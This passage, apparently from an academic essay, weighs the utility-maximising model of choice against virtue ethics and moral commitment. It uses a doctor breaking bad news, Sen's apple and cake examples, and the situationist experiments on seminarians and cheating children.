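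Even competition may not be strict enough to make firms maximise profit. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a market selects firms that make a profit, and Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer emphasise that this need not be the highest profit they could make. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management advice to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, mostly through routine practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock, that the firms had survived for years without. An economist can reply that the owners lacked information, and Bloom and his colleagues partly agree, but if so, the owners had not gained that information by surviving in a market.

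Institutions may also make people better maximisers. List and Millimet (2004) used field data to examine how far market experience reduces individual irrationality, and found considerable evidence that the market is "a catalyst for rationality". If traders learn consistency in a market and keep it when they leave, the institution has changed them as well as constrained them, as Hodgson describes. If they are consistent only while they trade, Satz and Ferejohn's explanation is enough. A researcher could test this by giving experienced traders a kind of choice that their market had never rewarded them for getting right.

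## The virtue-ethical account of practical judgement

Virtue ethicists are most interested in choices that no market or routine has trained a person to get right. For example, suppose a scan shows that Dr Shah's patient, Mr Lowe, has incurable cancer. He has come to the clinic alone, and his daughter is getting married in two days. Dr Shah has to decide what to tell him and when.

An economist would start by listing the doctor's options. She could tell the patient everything now, say only that the scan shows a problem, or put off the whole conversation until Monday. She then chooses the option she ranks highest, given what she knows and the 20 minutes she has. Virtue ethicists think this account starts too late, because most of her skill goes into working out what matters in the situation and what she could do about it.

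### Aristotle's doctor

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defined practical wisdom as a reasoned and true capacity to act with regard to human goods. He contrasted it with a craft such as building. A builder who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who makes it by accident, because he could have got it right. But a doctor who upsets a patient on purpose has less practical wisdom than one who does so by accident. Practical wisdom is therefore not a skill that can be used for any end.

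Practical judgement also depends on recognising particular things. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. Similarly, Dr Shah may know that patients have a right to the truth and still fail to notice that Mr Lowe, who keeps talking about his wedding speech, is asking her to wait. Aristotle compared this kind of recognition to seeing that a figure is a triangle. He thought it took long experience, and that this was why young people could be gifted mathematicians but not have practical wisdom.

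Despite the comparison with sight, a wise person reasons her way to a decision and can justify it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* points out. Her reasoning also has to be sound. If Dr Shah waits until Monday because she has confused Mr Lowe with a patient who asked her to wait, she has not deliberated well by Aristotle's standard, even if waiting is best for Mr Lowe and someone who judged her only by the outcome would find nothing wrong.

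Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to reach any goal, good or bad. A clever doctor might use her insight into Mr Lowe to sell him a useless treatment. But Aristotle also wrote that "virtue makes the goal right, practical wisdom the things leading to it", and that doctors do not deliberate about whether to heal. On the obvious reading, Dr Shah's character gives her the right goals and her practical wisdom finds the means. An economist could accept this by calling her goals preferences and describing her as a utility maximiser whose preferences are admirable.

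### Working out the goal

David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, gives a different reading, on which something can be "toward" an end in two ways. It can be a means to the end, as a cloak is a means of keeping warm, or it can itself count as achieving the end or part of it. Morphine is a means to Mr Lowe's comfort, and Dr Shah could replace it with any drug that worked as well. Answering Mr Lowe's questions truthfully, by contrast, is itself part of treating him well.

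If so, she can reason about her ends as well as her means. She begins with the vague aim of treating Mr Lowe well and asks what that would mean this afternoon. She remembers a patient who was furious to discover that his family had known for weeks. She concludes that treating Mr Lowe well includes letting him decide how much to hear today. She has reached this more specific aim by reasoning.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant this. *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?* (Crifasi, 1998) offers an alternative reading, in which practical wisdom still plays a vital part in settling how a person puts a virtue into practice. But the argument doesn't depend on Aristotle's authority, since people plainly do revise vague aims in this way.

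An economist can reply that Dr Shah is simply gathering information. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Mr Lowe wants to hear everything today, and values the possible results like this:

| | He wants to hear everything today (70%) | He would rather wait (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him everything | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Wait until Monday | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Ask him, then do as he prefers | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

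If the doctor could not ask her patient, she would tell him everything. Asking raises her expected utility by 2.4, so she should ask unless the question itself would do more harm than that. Constrained maximisation can therefore explain why a good doctor pays attention to the patient in front of her.

But somebody had to put the numbers in the table, and on Wiggins's account doing so is a large part of deliberating. The table also covers only the answers Dr Shah expected. Suppose Mr Lowe says he wants to know everything, and wants her help keeping it from his daughter until Sunday. Dr Shah now has to decide whether helping a patient hide his illness is part of looking after him. An economist can add a row for this only after someone has thought of it.

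The economist's best reply is that a model may leave out how people form their ends. This is reasonable when people's ends stay the same for long enough to predict what they will do, as Nadia's probably do in the café, but less reasonable when they form their ends during the episode the model is supposed to explain. Jonsson (2011), in *On utilitarianism vs virtue ethics as foundations of economic choice theory*, argues that people can to some extent choose what they want to want. If Dr Shah did that this afternoon, her earlier choices may be a poor guide to what she did next.

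### Goods of different kinds

Martha Nussbaum raises another objection in *The Discernment of Perception* (1990). She rejects what she calls metricity, the idea that all the options in a choice contain different amounts of one valuable thing. If this were true, Dr Shah would only have to measure how much of that thing each option offered. Nussbaum thinks that honesty, comfort and a father's last happy weekend are valuable in different ways, and that anyone who treated them as amounts of the same thing would misunderstand all three.

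This is a good objection to Bentham, who thought everything worth having was an amount of pleasure. It does not apply to the modern theory, because things can be ranked without being amounts of the same substance. A judge at a village show can rank a cake above a marrow without believing that the cake contains more of something found in both. Dr Shah can rank her three options in the same way.

Her table needs more than a ranking, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utilities does not assume a common substance either. It relies on choices between risks, which doctors have to make because they often speak without knowing how the patient will take the news.

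Aristotle may not have wanted more than this. Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, notes that Aristotle called the idea of a universal common measure absurd and denied that knowledge and money share a measure. But on Wiggins's reading, Aristotle need only hold that a person can discern which action is better from the point of view of living well. If she can always do that, she can rank the actions open to her.

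So the objection succeeds only if there are cases where she cannot. The economist Andrew Yuengert (2012) thinks there are. In *Approximating Prudence*, he examines how much of Aristotle's account a mathematical model could capture. He argues that knowing about ultimate goods such as truth and friendship doesn't make them comparable, and that people commit themselves to a way of life when they choose between them. On this view, a young doctor who chooses candour over comfort is partly deciding what sort of doctor to be. Before she chose, she may have had no ranking of the two, only a gap like the one between Thornley's egg and album.

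Nussbaum also concludes that a right choice can leave something to regret. Someone who takes £50 instead of £40 has no reason to miss the £40, because the £50 contains it. But if Dr Shah rightly tells Mr Lowe everything, she has still spoilt his weekend, and her honesty does not restore it. A ranking of her options on Thursday does not show this loss. It may later lead her to telephone him on Sunday evening. An economist can account for the call by letting her utility on Sunday depend on what she gave up on Thursday, but he would have to know that she saw it as a loss.

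### The protocol and the patient

Doctors do have rules for breaking bad news. In 2000 Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published SPIKES, a six-step protocol for cancer doctors. The doctor finds a private place and sits down, asks what the patient already understands, and asks how much he wants to know. She then gives the news in plain words and small pieces, responds to his feelings and agrees a plan with him.

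John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules could contain everything a virtuous person knows. However carefully the rules were written, applying them mechanically would be obviously wrong in some cases. Suppose Dr Shah reaches the third step and Mr Lowe says "Everything" while staring at the floor. She suspects he is saying what he thinks a brave man would say. The protocol could include a rule about checking that patients mean what they say, but she would need judgement to tell when a patient did not mean it, and applying a further rule for that would need judgement too.

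Aristotle also thought that no set of rules could settle every practical problem. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that some actions, such as murder and theft, are always wrong, so some rules have no exceptions. A short rulebook could therefore always be right, as long as it left out most of the decisions Dr Shah faced that afternoon.

Dr Shah's choices may be consistent even if nobody can write down the rules behind them. People speak their own language grammatically without being able to state its grammar. If she treats two patients alike whenever she notices the same things about them, her choices follow a pattern, and some utility function may fit it even though no one could write it out. GARP can still be used to test her choices, because it doesn't require her to explain them.

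This reply preserves the claim that a utility function exists, but an economist who wants to predict or advise has to write the function down. If McDowell is right, any version the economist writes will sometimes be wrong about what Dr Shah does, and the economist won't be able to say in advance when.

However, uncodified judgement is often less consistent than its admirers suppose. For *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians' diagnoses from personality test scores and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On average, the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula weighs the scores the same way every time. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts with formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on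 average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

Those studies concern predictions from a fixed list of facts, whereas McDowell is interested in how someone sees which facts matter. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this research in the 1950s, gave an example that fits McDowell's view. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl worried that experts find such exceptions too often. Dr Shah's suspicion about Mr Lowe might be an insight or an excuse to put off a conversation she is dreading.

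McDowell also held that a virtuous person sees that temptations give her no reason to act, rather than weighing them and finding them outweighed. Dr Shah could avoid the conversation by going home early, but if she is virtuous, this does not count even slightly in favour of leaving. An economist can model this by removing the option or by giving it no value in this situation. The difference from ordinary weighing would show only if someone kept raising the temptation, because a doctor who was weighing would eventually leave and McDowell's virtuous doctor never would. Even then, no finite series of offers could distinguish her from a doctor who would leave only for a very large one.

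### Goods inside a practice

Alasdair MacIntyre's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) concerns where Dr Shah learnt her desires. He defines a practice, such as chess or medicine, as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and goods that people can get only by taking part. Money and fame are external goods, which people can get in many other ways.

In his example, an adult pays a child in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Later she may come to enjoy the analysis and the contest for their own sake. If she cheats then, she defeats herself, because winning that way gives her none of what she now wants. Similarly, part of the point of medicine for Dr Shah is to help a frightened man through a conversation like this one, and a prize for the best patient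 survey scores would not be a substitute.

The argument refutes the claim that people maximise only external payoffs. It does less to undermine the weaker claim that some utility function fits their choices. The child can rank an honest win above an honest loss and an honest loss above a win by cheating, since the options in a ranking can include how she gets something as well as what she gets. Stigler and Becker can even explain her change of heart, since they argued that practice makes people better at enjoying music.

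MacIntyre argues, more strongly, that beginners cannot rank these goods because they do not yet know what the goods are. The child could not have judged for herself whether the pleasures of chess were worth the effort, so she had to trust someone who already played. If she estimated the value of those pleasures, as an economist might say, she could only have done so by relying on other people's judgement.

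Relying on a practice is risky because its experts can all be wrong. In a survey published in 1961, Donald Oken found that about 90 per cent of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, when Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated his questions at another hospital, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. The doctors of 1961 were experienced and probably sure they knew what patients needed. MacIntyre allows for such changes because he thinks a healthy practice includes arguments about its own standards. But patients and courts, who were outside the practice of medicine, also pushed doctors to change.

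### Is the market a practice?

MacIntyre thinks that exposing practices to the market tends to corrupt them. The economists Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden answered him on his own terms in 2013, by arguing that the market is itself a practice. On their account, its purpose is mutual benefit, and its virtues are the traits that help people to achieve it. These include trustworthiness, alertness to opportunities, respect for customers' tastes, acceptance of competition, and a stoical attitude to reward, because markets do not always pay people what they deserve. A virtuous trader intends her trades to benefit her customers as well as herself, rather than benefiting them only as a side effect of pursuing her own interest.

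Suppose a private patient, Mr Lowe, would gladly pay £900 for another scan that would tell him nothing useful. A doctor who maximised her income would sell it to him. A doctor with Bruni and Sugden's virtues would refuse, because only she would gain, but she would charge for the consultation without embarrassment. Their argument defends markets, not the maximising model. If they are right, the claim that people maximise payoffs can be false even in ordinary trade, where economists have most often relied on it.

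In *The Problem of Virtue in Economics*, Yuengert (2018) values Bruni and Sugden's analysis but notes how far it departs from Aristotle. They derive their virtues from the purpose of the market and justify them by individual autonomy, without any account of what a human life is for. They identify that purpose as mutual benefit, mainly from the writings of economists. But on MacIntyre's view, one finds the purpose of a practice by understanding what it means to the people who take part, and economists' writings are weak evidence of what traders intend.

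### Prudence without the other virtues

McCloskey's charge that economics keeps only prudence overlaps with much of this account. She thinks it dropped six other virtues, with justice, courage and temperance coming from the classical tradition and faith, hope and love from the Christian one. Prudence, she says, is found in every form of life. Dr Shah needs more than prudence that afternoon, because she owes Mr Lowe the truth, needs some courage to tell it, and may have to help him find something he can still hope for.

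McCloskey also complains that the maximising agent, whom she calls "Max U", "doesn't have to talk" (quoted in Ianulardo and Stella). This is not quite fair, because game theorists have studied talk since at least 1982, when Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an expert who advises someone with different interests. In their model, words matter when they convey information. That explains why Dr Shah tells Mr Lowe what the scan shows, but not why she stays for another ten minutes after he has understood it and says nothing new.

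Part of the charge depends on what "prudence" means. Yuengert (2012), in *Practical Wisdom, or Thinking about What to Do*, avoids the word because it now suggests the pursuit of narrow self-interest, often in conflict with morality. Aristotle thought nobody could have practical wisdom without the other virtues, so if economists had kept prudence in his sense, they could not have dropped the others.

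Economists have tried to restore some of the others by adding tastes for fairness and altruism to the utility function and by studying self-control. Yuengert thinks these additions only resemble virtues. In the models, fairness follows a fixed formula regardless of context, and more self-control is always better, whereas temperance means feeling the right amount for the situation. Aristotle would not have admired a doctor whose perfect self-control let her sit unmoved while Mr Lowe wept.

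### What constrained choice leaves out

Yuengert traces these failures to the framework itself. Standard models assume that people are already competent at choosing, so they leave no room for people to improve. Aristotle's account is largely about the gap between people as they are and people as they could be. Yuengert acknowledges that behavioural economists reintroduced such a gap, but their ideal is still the utility maximiser of the standard models.

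In the standard model, it also makes no difference who chooses. If a colleague gave Mr Lowe the same news in the same words, the outcome would be the same. For Aristotle, acting well is part of what makes Dr Shah's own life good, so she would lose something if the colleague acted in her place. Yuengert concedes that an economist can include the value of choosing in Dr Shah's preferences.

Yuengert's most interesting point is about contingency, meaning the features of a situation that make it unlike any other. The table gave Mr Lowe a 70 per cent chance of wanting to hear everything. If that figure came from a survey of cancer patients, it didn't account for his being on his own and having a wedding to go to. Dr Shah could look only at patients in his position, but there may never have been any. An economist would reply that Dr Shah's probabilities can be degrees of belief, which require no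 survey. Yuengert answers that she must first notice what to have beliefs about. A doctor cannot know in advance that Mr Lowe's wedding speech doesn't matter, even though a modeller can decide in advance to ignore it.

He does not think that economists should therefore give up their models. He compares economics to an eye, which is no worse for being unable to hear as long as nobody concludes that there are no sounds. He also says that other critics underestimate what economists can model, which includes internal conflict and some kinds of uncertainty. He thinks the research on "non-cognitive skills", such as perseverance and conscientiousness, comes closest to virtue. Economists in this field treat a good habit as something that makes a person more capable, like a qualification, rather than as part of her utility function. But he says that such a habit still lacks judgement, and that someone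 who is equally conscientious about everything is obsessive.

Yuengert claims that no model of constrained utility maximisation could capture virtue, however creative the modeller. His survey of existing models shows only that none has done so yet. The stronger claim depends on McDowell's argument that nobody can write down what a wise person sees.

### Seminarians in a hurry

The virtue-ethical account assumes that some people have a settled character. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris have used experiments to question this, arguing that small features of a situation predict what people do better than their character does.

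One of their main examples is *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), by John Darley and Daniel Batson. Forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk and then walked to another building to record it. Before they left, the experimenter told some of them that they were late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

| What the experimenter told them | Students | Offered help |
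|---|---|---|
| They had a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| They should go straight over | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| They were late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

About half of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured man whom two religious officials have passed by. Of these, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of those whose talk was about jobs. That difference could have been due to chance, though a study of 40 people could easily miss a real effect. The students' answers to questions about their religious beliefs did not predict who would stop.

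An economist can easily explain this result. A student gives up more by stopping when he is late, so he is less likely to stop, just as people buy less of something when its price rises. The result is harder for virtue ethicists to explain, because they would expect compassionate people to stop even when they are a few minutes late. But Darley and Batson thought that some of the students who hurried past felt torn because the experimenter was depending on them to arrive, so the choice was not simply between kindness and convenience.

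It would be a bigger problem for both the utility-maximising model and the virtue-ethical account if people behaved differently when the situation gave them no reason to. Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported such a result in 1972. Of 16 people who had just found a coin in a public telephone, 14 helped a woman who dropped her papers, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Finding a small coin doesn't make helping easier or give anyone a better reason to help. However, later researchers tried to repeat the result and failed.

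### Children who cheat

The other main example is a much larger study from the 1920s, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. For example, children marked their own tests with the answers in front of them, reported their own scores in athletic contests and handled boxes of coins when they thought nobody was checking. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reports an average correlation of only about 0.23 between one kind of honesty test and another.

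Suppose half of the children cheat on each of two tests. With a correlation of 0.23, about 62 per cent of those who cheated on the first would also cheat on the second, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. That a child copied answers is therefore only weak evidence that she will steal. Doris concludes that people have at most narrow traits, such as honesty in spelling tests, rather than honesty in general.

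A single test is a poor measure of anyone's honesty. Accidents such as boredom or a bad seat matter less when a researcher averages several tests. If the average correlation between single tests is 0.23, the standard formula for combining tests implies that total scores on two sets of nine would correlate at about 0.73. Hartshorne and May's results are therefore consistent with children differing quite reliably in how honest they are over many occasions, even though nobody could predict what one child would do on a given occasion.

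The effect of a situation can also look larger than it is, because researchers usually report situational effects as percentages and personality effects as correlations. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted several famous situational results to correlations and found that hurry in Darley and Batson's study correlated with helping at about 0.4. That is stronger than the usual correlation between a personality measure and a single act, but it leaves most of the variation in helping unexplained.

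### Virtue ethicists' replies

Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *Errors about Errors* (2002) that Hartshorne and May decided for themselves which acts were dishonest. A child might think that loose change belongs to whoever finds it, but that lying to a teacher is shameful. If she keeps the coins and tells the truth, she is following her own idea of honesty consistently. Research on aggression gives this some support. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright watched children at a summer camp for six weeks and reported in 1994 that many showed a stable pattern of aggression across situations. One child might regularly lash out when other children teased him but not when an adult warned him, and another might do the opposite.

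This reply resembles an economist's defence of the man who chooses stew on cold days and salad on hot ones, and it carries the same risk. A virtue ethicist who redescribes the situation after every lapse can never be proved wrong. Shoda and his colleagues avoided this problem by checking that the patterns they found on some days held on others.

Rachana Kamtekar added in 2004 that the experiments measure the wrong thing. On her view, a virtue works together with a person's reasoning about everything else that matters to them, and is not an isolated tendency to help or to tell the truth. A doctor who passed the man in the doorway because she was running to a cardiac arrest would count as unhelpful in Darley and Batson's data.

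Another answer is that few people are virtuous. Aristotle thought practical wisdom was rare, that children lacked it, and that even fairly good people needed laws and the threat of punishment. On that view, we would expect most hurried students to walk on and most children to cheat sometimes, and the one in ten hurried students who stopped may be the interesting cases.

Saying that practical wisdom is rare defends Aristotle's ideal but weakens it as a rival to utility maximisation. If hardly anybody has practical wisdom, it cannot explain what most people do, any more than the theory of a perfect maximiser can. It would then compete with utility maximisation only as an account of how a rational agent ought to choose. Virtue ethicists can avoid this by treating practical wisdom as a matter of degree, so that ordinary people have some of it, but they then need a way to measure how much.

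### Measuring practical wisdom

Catherine Darnell, Blaine Fowers and Kristján Kristjánsson tried to measure practical wisdom in 2022. They divided it into four functions: noticing what is morally important in a situation, weighing conflicting considerations, having a general idea of a good life, and bringing one's emotions into line with one's judgement. They measured each with existing questionnaires and found that a statistical model with a single underlying factor fitted the answers reasonably well. People who scored higher on this factor also reported more helpful behaviour. But self-report is a weak test of what people notice, because someone who overlooks other people's distress will also be unaware that she does so.

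Igor Grossmann and his colleagues measure something narrower, which they call wise reasoning. It includes admitting the limits of one's knowledge and considering others' points of view. In a 2016 diary study, they found that how wisely the same person reasoned varied a great deal from one day's problem to the next. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Grossmann and Ethan Kross reported that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own. The difference disappeared when they asked people to think about their own case as an outsider would. Wise reasoning therefore also depends on the situation, and a simple instruction can improve it.

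A test of practical wisdom also needs a marking scheme, which is a kind of rulebook. If McDowell is right, no rulebook will always give the wisest person the highest mark. Medical examiners have met this problem. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Brian Hodges and colleagues had 42 students, trainees and experienced family doctors interview actors who played psychiatric patients. Examiners rated each person overall and also ticked off items on a checklist. The experienced doctors did better than the others on the overall ratings but not on the checklists.

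We would expect this if experienced doctors know which questions they can leave out. But the examiners could presumably see who was experienced, and may have given high ratings to a confident manner. The study also did not follow real patients, so it does not show whether Mr Lowe would have been better off with the higher-rated doctor.

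## Whether norms and moral motives fit in a utility function

Dr Shah might stay with a weeping patient because his distress upsets her, or because she thinks a doctor ought to stay. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) called the first motive sympathy and the second commitment. Sympathy makes a person's welfare depend on someone else's, while commitment means acting for a reason other than one's own welfare, even when doing so lowers it.

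An economist can easily include sympathy in a maximiser's utility function. If Dr Shah's utility is her own welfare plus half of Mr Lowe's, she will give up four units of her own welfare so that he gains ten. Sen thought that acting on sympathy was in a sense egoistic, because the sympathetic person feels better when the other person does. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, points out that someone can expect to feel better without making that her aim.

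Commitment is harder to recognise, because if Dr Shah would feel guilty all evening after leaving early, staying may be best for her own welfare too. Sen allows for this by asking whether she would still have stayed if staying had not been best for her. Peacock likewise concludes that whether a choice is a commitment depends on the reason for it, not on its effect on the person's welfare. If a pill could remove the guilt, a doctor who stayed only to avoid feeling guilty could take the pill and go home.

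In Sen's best-known example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. This would be a good answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he could now enjoy his friend's pleasure in the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners, even though this would leave him worse off. *Sen's Apples* therefore treats the case as a commitment to a social norm.

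A ranking based only on who gets which apple can't explain the boy's complaint, because he gets the small one either way. The ranking would also have to include who chose. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences often depend on the process of choice in this way, and that a suitably broad theory of maximising can allow for this.

### The guest who never takes the largest slice

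Sen also imagined a polite guest who likes cake but never takes the largest slice. If the plate holds slices of 60, 90 and 120 grams, he takes the 90-gram one. If someone else has taken the 120-gram slice, he takes the 60-gram one.

The guest's two choices violate the axiom of irrelevant alternatives, also called contraction consistency, which requires the best of three options to remain the best when one of the others is removed. They also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, since the first choice reveals a preference for 90 grams over 60 and the second reveals the opposite. No utility function that depends only on the slice he eats can fit both choices.

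*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes someone who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he hears there is also crème caramel. His choices have the same pattern as the guest's. They look foolish only because it is hard to think of a rule he might be following. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

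Sometimes a longer menu changes a choice by giving information. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. Suppose tea in a house without drugs is worth 10 to him, staying at home 6, and tea in a house with drugs 2. If he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the house is free of drugs, tea has an expected utility of 9.2, so he goes. The offer of cocaine reveals that there are drugs in the house, which reduces the value of tea to 2, so he stays at home. Ordinary expected utility theory therefore explains his change of mind, but not the guest's, because the presence of the largest slice gives the guest no information about the other two.

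An economist can deal with the guest by letting utility depend on the menu. For example, let the utility of a slice be its weight in grams, minus 100 if it is the largest on the plate:

| Slices on the plate | Utility of each slice | He takes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g and 90 g | 60 and −10 | 60 g |
| 60 g, 90 g and 120 g | 60, 90 and 20 | 90 g |
| 90 g and 120 g | 90 and 20 | 90 g |

The formula is short and covers plates that nobody has offered him yet, so it does more than redescribe his choices.

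The alternative is to treat the norm as a constraint. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an item that one may not take from it. The guest may not take 90 grams from the plate of two, or 120 grams from the plate of three. He prefers more cake to less, so he takes the largest slice the norm allows. Taking the 60-gram slice no longer reveals that he prefers it to the 90-gram one, which the norm had excluded. Bossert and Suzumura work out the conditions under which a ranking and a given norm together fit a person's choices.

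The two methods give the same choice for all three plates in the table, but they can give different choices when the temptation is greater. On a plate with slices of 60 and 300 grams, the large slice has a utility of 300 − 100 = 200 after the penalty, so the guest in the table takes it. The guest with a constraint still takes the 60-gram slice, because the constraint rules out the large slice however big it is.

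Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limit on what a norm may forbid, so an economist who wrote the list after watching the guest could make it fit any choices. The economist needs other evidence of the norm, such as what parents tell their children or what makes other guests frown. The list would also have to include exceptions. A guest should take the largest slice if the host cut it for him because it is his birthday, and recognising such cases is part of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

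### Can a maximiser be an altruist?

Hodgson argues in *Altruism and morality* that a utility maximiser cannot be an altruist. An altruist, as usually defined, helps others even when this may leave her worse off overall. A maximiser never willingly accepts less utility, so he helps someone only if he gains by it. Some economists say he gains a "warm glow", the pleasure of having helped. Hodgson replies that he is then still serving himself, unlike a parent who dives into a freezing river to save a child.

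This argument confuses utility as welfare with utility as a representation of how someone ranks her options. Suppose a woman gives a kidney to a stranger. On some measure of her welfare over the rest of her life, including any warm glow from giving, she scores 70 if she gives it and 75 if she keeps it. She still ranks giving first, so any utility function that represents her ranking must assign giving the higher number, say 2 rather than 1. She therefore maximises utility even though her welfare is 5 points lower than if she had kept the kidney, because the utility numbers only represent the order of her options.

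Hodgson's argument works against Bentham, who thought utility was a benefit, and against any economist who assumes that people give only for the warm glow. It fails against the modern definition of utility, but that definition has a drawback, which Hodgson also points out. Three people might each give a kidney, one because she feels for the stranger, one because she wants admiration and one because she believes it is her duty. All three rank giving above keeping, so the ranking doesn't distinguish their motives.

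The donors' different motives would lead them to different choices if the circumstances changed. The donor who wants admiration would lose interest if she had to give anonymously. If an economist included anonymous giving among the options, her ranking would differ from the others'. A utility function can therefore reflect some information about motives if it covers enough cases, but someone still has to think of the cases that distinguish one motive from another.

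Daniel Batson, who had earlier studied the hurried seminarians, designed such a case with his colleagues for *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). They asked 44 women students to watch Elaine, who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks, and gave each student a chance to take her place. They led half of the students to think that Elaine was very like them, in order to increase their empathy. Some students could leave soon if they refused to help, while others would have to go on watching. These are the proportions who offered to take the shocks:

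| | Could leave soon | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |

A student who only wanted to end her own discomfort had no need to help if she could leave. Most students who could leave did so instead of helping when Elaine seemed unlike them, but not when she seemed like them. Each group had only 11 students. Critics also suggested that the empathetic students may have helped to avoid guilt, which they would still have felt after leaving. Later experiments by Batson tested such explanations. Hodgson cites the whole body of work as evidence that explanations based on self-interest fail when people feel strong empathy.

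### What a ranking leaves out

Hodgson also thinks that moral judgements, unlike preferences, apply to other people whatever those people prefer. Someone who prefers tea does not blame people who drink coffee, but someone who thinks murder is wrong thinks so even when the murderer prefers to kill. Hodgson adds that most people would not commit murder even in a country that never punished it, and he cites Tom Tyler's research on how often people obey the law because they think it right. A utility function that ranks murder last cannot show whether the person finds murder wrong or merely unpleasant.

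Sen complained that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He thought that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". We need at least two orderings to describe the woman who gave her kidney, one for her welfare and another for her choice.

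Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, shares most of Sen's worries but opposes having several notions of preference. He would keep one and separately analyse the many things that determine it. This is tidier, and an economist can still say that duty outweighed the donor's welfare. But the analysis of what determines her preference explains her decision, and the preference itself only reflects the result.

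The economist Herbert Gintis defended the model but preferred to call it the "beliefs, preferences, and constraints" model, because people wrongly take "rational" to imply selfishness or conscious calculation. In his version, people act on what they believe and want, within the limits of what they can do, and they may want other people to do well. He accepted that experiments had refuted the selfish version, but not the general one.

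In a later paper, Gintis and Dirk Helbing wrote that the model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences", and that it does not imply that anyone is trying to maximise anything. Hodgson (2015), in *A Trojan Horse for Sociology*, accepts this description and criticises the model for it. Economists have applied the model to rats and even bacteria, so he doubts that we can learn much about morality from it, and he would rather explain how moral feelings evolved.

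Gintis and Hodgson disagree less about the facts than about what a model should do. Andreoni and Miller's results support Gintis, since most of their students gave consistently enough for a utility function to describe how their giving changed with its price, without anyone needing to know why they gave. Hodgson's complaint matters more when someone wants to change behaviour in a new way, as the day-care centres in Haifa did when they fined late parents.

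### Writing a morality as a ranking

Consequentialists hold that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Some philosophers have tried to put every plausible moral theory in this form by ranking outcomes suitably, a project known as consequentialising. Jamie Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argued that such a ranking can reproduce the verdicts of rival theories, including those on which people must keep promises or respect rights.

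Ruth, for example, has promised to meet a friend at the airport, but she could stop two strangers from breaking their promises by breaking hers. Many people think she should keep it anyway. This is hard to justify if all broken promises are equally bad, because one broken promise is better than two. But she can rank outcomes by counting her own broken promise as 3 and anyone else's as 1. Keeping her promise then gives a total of 2 and breaking it gives 3, so she should keep it. Each stranger has a similar ranking, in which his own broken promise counts as 3.

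Suppose instead that Ruth could prevent herself from breaking two promises tomorrow by breaking one today. In her ranking, one broken promise counts 3 against an outcome and two count 6, so breaking today's promise comes out better. If morality forbids this too, today's promise must count for more than tomorrow's, and she will need a new ranking tomorrow. She then resembles the person in Laibson's model of impatience, who maximises a different function each day.

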